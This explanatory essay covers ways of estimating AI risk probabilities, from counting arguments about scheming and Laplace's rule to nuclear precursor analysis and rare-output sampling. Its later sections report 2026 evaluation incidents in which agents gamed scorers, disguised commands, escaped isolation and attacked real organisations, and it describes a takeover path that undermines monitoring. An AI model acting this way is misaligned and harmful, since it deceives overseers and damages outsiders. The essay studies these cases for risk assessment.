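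Differences in volume may still help to predict which of several well-scoring networks training will find. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks which overfit occupy smaller regions of parameter space than networks which generalise, so a count over parameters correctly favours generalisation where a count over functions failed. Their result fits the volume hypothesis, that training tends to find the kinds of network that take up more of the parameter space. Earlier work they cite also supports this hypothesis. Chiang and colleagues guessed parameters at random until one guess scored well enough on the training data, and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those from gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. Mingard and colleagues found evidence that SGD samples functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to how often random parameters produce them.

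Scherlis and Belrose think that the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training draws samples exactly in proportion to volume and score, is probably false for real networks. They endorse looser forms, such as one that applies between separate regions but not within them. They also suggest that popular alternatives to plain SGD partly cancel simple functions' advantage in volume. If so, the correct measure depends on which training method developers choose, and a count that holds for one method may not hold for another.

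Extending this work to scheming would be hard. The method measures the region around one known network, but the probability of scheming depends on the total volume of all the regions that contain schemers, and nobody has a list of those regions. The estimates would also have to be very precise. An error of 1 per cent in the exponent of the Pythia figure, or 3.6 million, would change the probability by a factor of 10^3,600,000. To tell whether schemers outweigh non-schemers by ten to one, researchers would need to know the difference between two such exponents to within about one. Errors that affect both exponents equally would cancel, but there is no reason to expect the remaining errors to be that small.

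Researchers can also study what training favours without measuring volumes. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a system learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Astronomically many other strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the system learned to go for the coin. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a small change in the data can greatly shift what training selects. But the system was not aware that it was in training and could not have schemed, so the experiment is weak evidence about a system that could.

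Carlsmith made what he called a toy calculation of whether training would favour schemers. He assumed that a network can carry out at most 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence for each input, and that a schemer uses at least ten of them to work out that it should behave well. That takes about 0.1 per cent of its computation away from the task. He estimated that a schemer's goal, which can be simpler, would save at most 0.0001 per cent of the network's parameters. If a given percentage of computation matters about as much for performance as the same percentage of parameters, the extra reasoning hurts performance a thousand times more than the simpler goal helps it, and training should favour systems that don't scheme. The calculation may not apply to systems that can reason at length or remember an earlier decision to scheme.

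### When trained systems misbehave

In several experiments reported in 2025 and 2026, trained models deceived users or testers. These results have different implications for different versions of the counting argument, though people often treat them as support for counting arguments in general.

Findings about deception in trained models cannot support the strict argument's premise, which is about how many possible systems would scheme. A finding about one trained model shows what one selection process produced, just as seeing Bob in a Chinese restaurant tells us nothing about how many Chinese restaurants the city has. The findings are relevant to the hazy argument, on which scheming deserves weight unless there is good reason to think that training will not select it. They give us less reason to believe that ordinary training reliably removes deception and, if the deception is of the right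 kind, make a figure as low as 0.1 per cent harder to defend.

It is often unclear whether a result showing dishonesty is evidence of scheming. Carlsmith distinguished between systems that merely pretend to have better motives than they do, systems that understand their training and aim for a high score, and schemers, which aim for the score as a means to power later. A model that lies to a tester because lying earned reward in training is dishonest, but poorly designed rewards are enough to explain the lie without a long-term goal. A result is evidence of scheming only if it shows that the model behaved well for the sake of something it wanted after training.

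The same difficulty would arise if a developer's internal tests showed that a new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That would be direct evidence that training had not produced the behaviour the developer wanted, and it would weaken the comparison with overfitting, because the network would have failed to generalise as intended. But a model can exceed its authority because it has a hidden goal or because it pursues its assigned task too aggressively, and the test result would not show which was the cause. The tests would also have revealed the problem, which a successful schemer would have prevented.

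### From a count to a probability

The part that a count plays in a probability can be written as a short formula. Let *N*ₛ be the number of possible schemers that score well and *N*ₙ the number of non-schemers that do. Let *w*ₛ and *w*ₙ be the average probability that training ends at any particular member of each group. Then

odds of a schemer = (*N*ₛ ÷ *N*ₙ) × (*w*ₛ ÷ *w*ₙ).

The strict argument gives the first ratio and assumes the second is 1. To show how much the second ratio could matter, Carlsmith supposed that there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of SGD can halve the remaining possibilities, then 100 steps of selection against schemers make the second ratio 2^−100, and the odds are even. A large training run may have more than a million steps. If training favors schemers instead, the second ratio is above 1, and schemers could be likely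 even if the first ratio is small.

If we know the selection process, the second ratio is fixed and counting is an ordinary, reliable method. In a fair lottery every ticket has the same chance, so someone with 3 of 1,000 tickets has a 3/1,000 probability of winning. For neural networks, we know the distribution of starting values, which gives exact probabilities for what a network will be before training. Researchers understand how training turns that starting network into the finished system only for small networks and simple tasks. For the systems that people worry about, the second ratio could be very large or very small, and so could the odds.

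Even if we don't know the process, we can still prove by counting that something is possible. Goldstein's poisoned networks prove, without any need for a measure, that a perfect score on the training data does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, if many different long-term goals would lead a capable system to behave well in training, we can't infer which goal it has from its good behaviour there. That is a sound reason to look for other evidence about the system before relying on it, but it doesn't make 25 per cent a better estimate than 0.1 per cent.

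## Counting what has already happened

Most estimates of risk come from records. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed, without a theory of driving. Bernoulli recommended the same method for estimating the chance of death. People who distrust arguments about AI systems that nobody has built may also want to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from past events. There have been no AI catastrophes, so dividing their number by any number of years gives a probability of zero. Hardly anyone would accept that estimate, because the same reasoning would make everything that has never happened impossible.

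### No catastrophe in four years, or in seventy

Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the 1770s, turns a count of zero into a probability above zero. Suppose that every year carries the same unknown chance *p* of a catastrophe, and that one year does not affect another. Before looking at the record, we treat all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which applies the principle of indifference to the chance itself. If we knew *p*, the probability of *n* clean years in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the values of *p* gives

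∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same calculation, the probability of *n* + *m* clean years in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the probability that the next *m* years will be clean, given that the past *n* were. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *m* years is therefore

1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

To use the formula for AI, we have to decide when the record began. If we start when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, we have about four years without a catastrophe, and the chance of one in the next ten is 1 − 5/15, or 67 per cent. The chance falls to 1 − 71/81, or 12 per cent, if we count seventy years from 1956, when researchers held the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

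Neither figure is a usable estimate. Both use the same formula and the same number of catastrophes, but one is more than five times the other because their start dates differ. Both dates are reasonable. The systems of 1956 could not have caused a catastrophe, which is a reason to start later, but the same could be said of the chatbots of 2022.

Counting in days instead of years barely changes either figure. Four years is 1,461 days and ten years is about 3,652, so the 67 per cent becomes 3,652/5,114, or 71 per cent, and the 12 per cent rises by only about 0.15 of a percentage point. As the counting periods get shorter, the result approaches the length of the future window divided by the combined length of the past record and that window. The formula therefore gives roughly even odds that the event will happen within a future period as long as the past record.

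The estimate changes much more if some periods are more dangerous than others. Suppose the danger comes from each use of an AI system, and use has always doubled every year and will keep doubling. The next ten years will then contain 1,023 times as much use as all of history so far. If we count uses instead of years, the formula gives 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9 per cent.

Another problem is that, with no record at all, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the first year, which is absurdly high for most disasters. One way to start lower is to add imaginary years without a catastrophe to the record. Adding 98 of them reduces the first-year chance to 1 per cent. If the four real years since 2022 are then included, the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade is 10/113, or 9 per cent. With the seventy years since 1956 instead, it is 10/179, or 6 per cent. The choice of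 start date now matters less, but only because most of the years counted are imaginary.

Laplace did not think the rule was enough by itself. He calculated that if the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it would rise tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1, but he added that they were far higher for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The rule is for people who know only the count. It also assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year, which Leibniz's warning about new diseases gives us reason to doubt.

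A clean record is also harder to interpret if the event would leave nobody to record it. Imagine 800 inhabited planets, of which 400 are safe and 400 have a 50 per cent chance of extinction each century. After three centuries, all the safe planets and about 50 of the dangerous ones still have people on them. Everyone on those 450 planets has a history without an extinction, including the people on the dangerous ones. Writers on extinction call this an anthropic shadow.

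The clean record in this example is some evidence of safety, since only one in nine of the surviving planets is dangerous, compared with one in two at the start. Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence in this way, because nobody could have observed human extinction. The effect matters mainly for extinction, since an AI catastrophe that killed a hundred million people would leave plenty of witnesses. Not having seen one so far is therefore ordinary evidence.

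### Which past events are similar enough?

There are no AI catastrophes to count, but it may be possible to count catastrophes involving something similar. The difficulty is choosing what to compare AI with, because everything resembles many other things. A nineteen-year-old who drives a sports car in a quiet town is a teenage driver, a sports-car driver and a driver in that town, and each group has its own crash rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

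Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects the main alternative definitions. A person who reports a degree of belief that a driver will crash still has to decide which facts about him should settle it. She can avoid the question by saying that any consistent degree of belief will do, but then it is unclear why anyone should rely on hers. Hájek's partial solution was to treat every probability as relative to some condition, as a distance is always from somewhere. On that view, the driver has a probability of crashing given his age, and another given his age and his car, but no probability of crashing independent of any condition. This does not settle which condition to use in practice.

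The choice of past cases matters little for car insurance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers an insurer uses. The choice is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

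Narayanan and Kapoor considered three reference classes that people have proposed for AI and rejected all of them. One is the extinction of animal species. If a mammal species lasts a million years on average, its chance of dying out in any decade is about 1 in 100,000, which would make human extinction a remote worry. But we could narrow the class to the other human species that were alive when ours spread across the world, such as the Neanderthals, and all of those are extinct. Which class someone chooses will depend on whether they expect AI to be an ordinary hazard or a cleverer rival, and that is the disagreement the frequencies were supposed to settle.

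Another proposed class is past transformations of society. If we count only the rise of farming and the rise of industry, neither of which ended human control, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4 chance that the next transformation will end it. Widening the class to a thousand important inventions lowers the chance to 1/1,002. Again the answer depends on how broadly we define the class, and historians have no reason to prefer a definition that suits this question.

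Accidents that cause mass deaths, such as dam failures and leaks from chemical plants, have happened often enough to have a rate. We might learn something from them about AI systems that fail while running dangerous equipment. But after a dam fails, people can still repair it, prosecute the builders and change the rules. A takeover by AI systems would be permanent because it would remove people's ability to respond, and the record of industrial accidents has no examples of that.

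Narayanan and Kapoor objected that none of the three classes bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they regard as the main unknowns. This is a strong objection to using the classes for existential catastrophes, but a weaker one to using accidents and epidemics to think about misuse, where an AI system might help people do more of what they have done before. Even for misuse, forecasters would have to adjust the past rate for how much the system helps, and past events provide no data on that.

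### From small events to large ones

Researchers can sometimes use records of small events to estimate how often large ones happen. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid hit the Earth and cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts. The number of impacts falls in a regular pattern as their energy rises, so researchers can extend the pattern to energies nobody has observed. They can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe.

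The simplest relationship of this kind is a power law, in which the number of events of at least size *x* is proportional to *x*^−*a*, where *a* is fixed. If *a* is 1, every tenfold increase in size makes events ten times rarer. A record with 1,000 events of size 10 or more should then contain about 100 of size 100 or more, and we would expect 0.001 of size 10 million or more. Extrapolating that far is reasonable for asteroids because collisions produce rocks of all sizes, and the same physics governs how they move and what they do when they land.

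Deaths from terrorism follow a power law too, but extrapolating from them is much less reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, took a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and extended its trend to the whole human population. The result was a 3 in a billion chance of terrorists causing human extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advised readers not to take the number very seriously. The trend held over about three powers of ten in deaths, from small attacks to the largest, and the extrapolation extends it by another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the probability would be at least 1,000 times lower.

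The slope also changed during those 50 years, with an exponent that ranged from 1.5 to 3. Over seven powers of ten, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of 10^(7 × 1.5), or about thirty billion. There is reason to expect such instability, because an attack that killed a billion people would need a different kind of weapon from the bombs and guns that make up most of the record, and so would depend on factors that we can't measure by counting bombings.

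Extrapolating from deaths that involve AI would be worse still. titotal pointed out that there are far too few of them to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI systems. If most of the deaths so far came from, say, crashes of self-driving cars, extrapolating from them might help predict larger crashes, but not whether a more capable system could take control of a company or help someone design a virus.

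As titotal observed, we can reliably estimate the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will head for the Earth, but not the chance that people would manage to deflect it. This problem is greater for AI, where almost everything depends on what people do.

### Near misses at nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not wait for reactors to melt down before estimating how likely they are to do so. It studies precursors, which are lesser events that could have developed into an accident. The basic formula is

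expected accidents per year = precursors per year × average chance that a precursor escalates.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee recommended this sort of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Plant operators must report certain failures, and analysts estimate how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage. If equipment was out of order without causing a shutdown, they estimate how much the outage raised that risk while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the estimate is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

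In 1975 an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame set fire to the cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and the operators had to cool it with other pumps. The NRC puts the chance that this event would lead to core damage at 0.4. Three years later, a power supply for instruments failed at Rancho Seco in California, and the faulty readings hid the fact that a steam generator was running dry. The NRC puts the chance of core damage from that event at 0.3.

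The method does not require many accidents, but we can compare its results with the few that have happened. The NRC's probabilities of core damage for the 49 significant precursors from 1973 to 2002 add up to about 1.02, so near misses like these would produce about one damaged core on average. American power reactors had one in that period, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list because the core was damaged. The match is encouraging, but a single accident is a weak test, and Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 0.7 of the 1.02.

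A few events often dominate in this way. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Someone who only counted near misses would therefore learn little about the danger. But an event with a low figure can still matter. In September 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the NRC's figure for the event is one in a thousand. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core partly melted.

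The figures for escalation come from a computer model of each plant, which lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and the probability of each failure. After an incident, analysts set the failed parts as out of action in the model and recalculate the probability of core damage. They then consider what the crew could have done to recover. Pumps, valves and backup generators are numerous and fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Analysts can therefore calculate the chance of escalation from these rates, though human error and the design of the model still require a lot of judgement.

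### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident from OpenAI's offices over six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research.

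The investigators found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they acted on the mistaken belief that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent at least once appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The investigators warned that their records were incomplete and that they had relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of them.

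OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one case, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

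These events count as precursors because they share early steps with some of the ways AI systems might escape human control. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. But four of the six involved the same organisation and the same faulty test, so counting incidents instead of runs gives one incident per 47,000 runs. Both figures combine how often the test was faulty with how often a model attacked once it could reach a real system. Models might have attacked in a much larger share of the runs that reached a real system, but Anthropic did not say how many did.

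The Hugging Face incident is harder to count. It could count as one attack or as 700 agents joining an attack, but the 700 were not independent trials, because they recruited and instructed one another. The number of known incidents also depends on whether companies look for them. Anthropic found its three only after it went back through old transcripts, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Laws require nuclear operators to report failures, so the NRC's count depends much less on whether a company chooses to look.

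### How likely was it to get worse?

Estimating the probability of catastrophe from the frequency of break-ins also requires an estimate of the chance that a break-in escalates. If developers carry out a million similar runs next year, about 43 would break into a real organisation at Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. The risk for the year is about 0.004 per cent if each break-in has a one-in-a-million chance of growing into a catastrophe, and about 35 per cent if that chance is one in a hundred. Rereading all 141,006 transcripts would not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

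People who know the incidents well interpret them very differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought agents could probably set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. Those agents could then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might come to control how later systems were developed, at a time when governments and armies depended on those systems.

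Her "50%" describes how far things had gone, so it can't be used as the probability of escalation. A climber who is halfway up a mountain may be almost certain to reach the top, or may have no way past the next cliff. Her account of the later stages identifies what someone would need to estimate, but it is an argument about what could happen, and none of those stages happened in July. One reason for concern is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried harder to hide might be much more difficult to stop.

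Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to a failure of its testing than of the models' values. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the company saw no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. It also said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic has an interest in a mild interpretation, and some of its evidence counts against one. In all four runs against one organisation, the model Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but as Anthropic acknowledged, three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

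Both readings may be right about their own incidents, since the agents at OpenAI worked together on a much larger scale. But estimating a probability means turning such readings into a chance of escalation, and reasonable people could differ on that chance by a factor of thousands. Nuclear analysts avoid most of this difficulty because they know which safety systems must fail before a stuck valve damages the core, and roughly how often each one fails, but nobody has a comparable list for AI.

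AI systems also change faster than reactors do. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. The July frequencies may already be out of date, since better precautions may have lowered the current rates and more capable models may have raised them.

Researchers could learn more about escalation by experiment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that investigators ask, among other things, whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances. To test this, researchers could put the same model in a similar situation many times, change one condition, such as what it stands to gain or whether anyone seems to be watching, and count how often it goes further. The measured frequency would replace part of the judgement about escalation, at least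 for the early steps that researchers can stage safely.

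## Sampling the behaviour of one model

Running the same model many times in a staged situation is almost like drawing tokens from Bernoulli's urn. A trained model's parameters are fixed, so researchers can copy it, give it as many inputs as their budget allows and count how often it does something harmful. This is the only part of the subject where researchers can produce new cases at will, though each new version of the model needs a new count.

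To make clear what they are estimating, the researchers have to specify a model *M*, a distribution *D* from which they draw inputs, and a test *C* that gives 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity as

Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from *D*.

This is the share of inputs that lead to a harmful output, counting each input as often as it comes up. *D* might be the requests that customers sent last month, and *C* might be a second model that grades each answer. For an agent, one input can be a whole task, and the output is everything the agent does while working on it. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. The probability therefore accounts for randomness in both the input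 and the model's answer.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing on each input, and *n* independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we reject any value of *p* that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

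Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. A bound of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials in total to reach one in a million.

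The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. From three million clean trials, we cannot tell whether the rate is one in ten million or one in ten billion. If we start, as Laplace did, by giving every value of *p* equal weight, we get almost the same 95 per cent upper bound, 3/(*n* + 1).

Reporting the bound also removes an incentive to collect little data. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that a company which reports only the observed frequency has this incentive, because with little data it may see no failures and can then estimate the probability as zero. Under the rule of three, a company that saw no failures in 30 trials would have to report a bound of about 10 per cent.

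Software engineers met this limit long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the reliability required of critical software was often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In 2011, they recalled writing the paper in response to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers running day and night would take 34 years, and any repair to the software in that time would mean they were testing a different program. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508-7 states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical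 testing.

Language models are quicker to test, since a short answer takes seconds and many copies can run at once. A large developer could ask a model three million short questions, but it would be much harder to run three million agent tasks that each take hours and need somebody to check them.

### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling needs far fewer trials. The tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for how much likelier those inputs are there than in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails only when three particular words all appear in the input, and each word appears independently in 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, so the true failure rate is one in a million. The tester generates inputs in which each word appears independently half the time, so all three appear in one input out of eight. This combination is (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008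 times as likely in ordinary inputs as in the generated ones, so each failure counts as 0.000008 of a failure. A thousand generated inputs should produce about 125 failures, which gives an estimate of 125 × 0.000008 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, give or take about 8 per cent.

In general, if *d*(*x*) is the probability of an input under the ordinary distribution and *q*(*x*) its probability under the new one, the failure rate is the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) × *d*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over inputs drawn from the new distribution. However, the tester has to know which inputs are likely to cause failures. If a fourth word also causes them and the new distribution hardly ever includes it, the estimate will probably be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

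Wu and Hilton automated the search for such inputs in three very small language models. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, and picked target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. One form of importance sampling more often selected individual input tokens that made the target token more likely to come next. Another used a random walk through whole inputs, which let it find combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models.

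Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the rates without finding any input that produced the target. In its last step, a language model converts a list of internal numbers, called activations, into a score for every possible next token. They recorded the activations for *n* ordinary inputs, split each list into two uncorrelated parts, and joined every first part to every second part. This turns *n* real cases into *n*² artificial ones, or 65,536 into 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of artificial cases in which the target token gets the highest score.

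Suppose, for example, that the model outputs the target only if both parts are unusual, and that each part is unusual in one input out of 1,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 65 unusual examples of each part, even if no single input has both, and recombining them gives the correct answer of one in a million. But this assumes that the parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If the unusual values always occurred together, the true rate would be one in 1,000.

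Importance sampling gave better estimates in these tests. Wu and Hilton still wanted to develop the second approach, because searching for inputs that cause a rare output is sometimes hopeless. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can calculate that output's probability by treating the result as random. Similarly, if an AI system misbehaved only on seeing some obscure signal, a search might fail to find that signal.

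The advantage of importance sampling may not carry over to real use. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the same methods on the same small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results using the true rates of other tokens, which a tester working on a real model would not know.

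Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, which estimates the probability of the rare event through a series of thresholds. If one case in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, then one case in a million passes all six. The tester can estimate each fraction from a modest sample. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination scored better when the grading penalized underestimates heavily, so the choice of method depends partly on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm.

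These experiments concern one token from a toy model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from five publicly available chat models. They gave each model 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. By the rule of three, even a request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts could have a harmful-answer rate of up to three in 10,000.

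To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues changed a model's activations to make it more willing to comply. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Their estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around one in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 answers per request from the original model, which is too few to show whether estimates far below one in 10,000 are right.

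### Forecasting the worst input

A developer who has tested a thousand inputs may want to know about the worst of the next hundred thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, to address this problem. For each query, they measured the probability that one answer would show the harmful behaviour. This "elicitation probability" can be above zero even if no answer in the test was harmful, so the test can still provide information about how close the model came to failing.

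They converted each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the theory suggests that for high enough scores

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. The score that only one query in *n* exceeds is therefore −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test and extended the line to larger values of *n*.

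Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same fraction, where *p* is the riskiest query's probability of producing a harmful answer. Suppose *p* is 10^−6 for the riskiest query in 100 and 10^−4 for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to about 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries in which none had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer would therefore lead to a forecast of about one in 60 for the worst query in a deployment a hundred times larger.

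Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If this figure and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of more than 3,000. Of all the forecasts, 34 per cent were too low.

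The method worked better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, seek power or resist being shut down. When no test prompt had made the model favour the bad option, the average error was a factor of about 1.5 (0.19 orders of magnitude). But a model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real task.

Angell and colleagues later extended this work, using their own estimates for tested queries to predict the average and worst risks among untested ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers ten models with public parameters and two frontier models. Its method provokes models into consuming excessive computing resources, then estimates how often their consumption would exceed a given level on a reference set of prompts. The paper also notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how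 often models misbehave on prompts like those of real users, loses resolution when the behaviour is very rare.

### Ten runs out of 122

Some harmful behaviour is common enough to count directly. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. That is a rate of 8.2 per cent. For a 95 per cent interval, we can keep every value of *p* that satisfies

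|10/122 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122),

which gives a range from 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

This range applies only to further runs under the same conditions, which were unusual. Shivam reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Business Standard, August 2026) that AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. The runs involved seven models, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

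The 8.2 per cent is therefore an average over very different models. Suppose, for illustration, that each model had about 17 runs. Mythos 5 would then have misbehaved in about half of its runs. The five models with no recorded incidents would have 87 runs between them, which gives an upper bound of about 3.4 per cent for their average rate.

The runs also affected one another. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent deliberately left access details and instructions where agents in other runs could find them. Trials that influence each other provide less information than the same number of independent trials. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to between about 3 and 23 per cent.

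AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times the rate of one in 23,500 from Anthropic's review, but AISI counted a wider range of actions and deliberately gave its agents internet access. An agent's chance of attacking outsiders depends on which model, task and safeguards people choose.

### From one input to a year

If people give a model *N* inputs in a year, and failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

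1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

or about 1 − e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. Angell and colleagues gave the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The average is one harmful answer a day, but some days will have none and others several. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, and over a week it is 99.9 per cent.

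The same model is therefore very unlikely to cause harm if the event is "this answer is harmful", and almost certain to cause harm if the event is "some answer this week is harmful". Gasiola and colleagues noted that a company could choose whichever event makes its system look safer, which matters because EU law defines risk partly by the probability of harm. They compared this to a 40 per cent chance of rain, which could mean rain at some point in the day or rain at any particular minute. In the second case, rain at some point in the day is close to certain.

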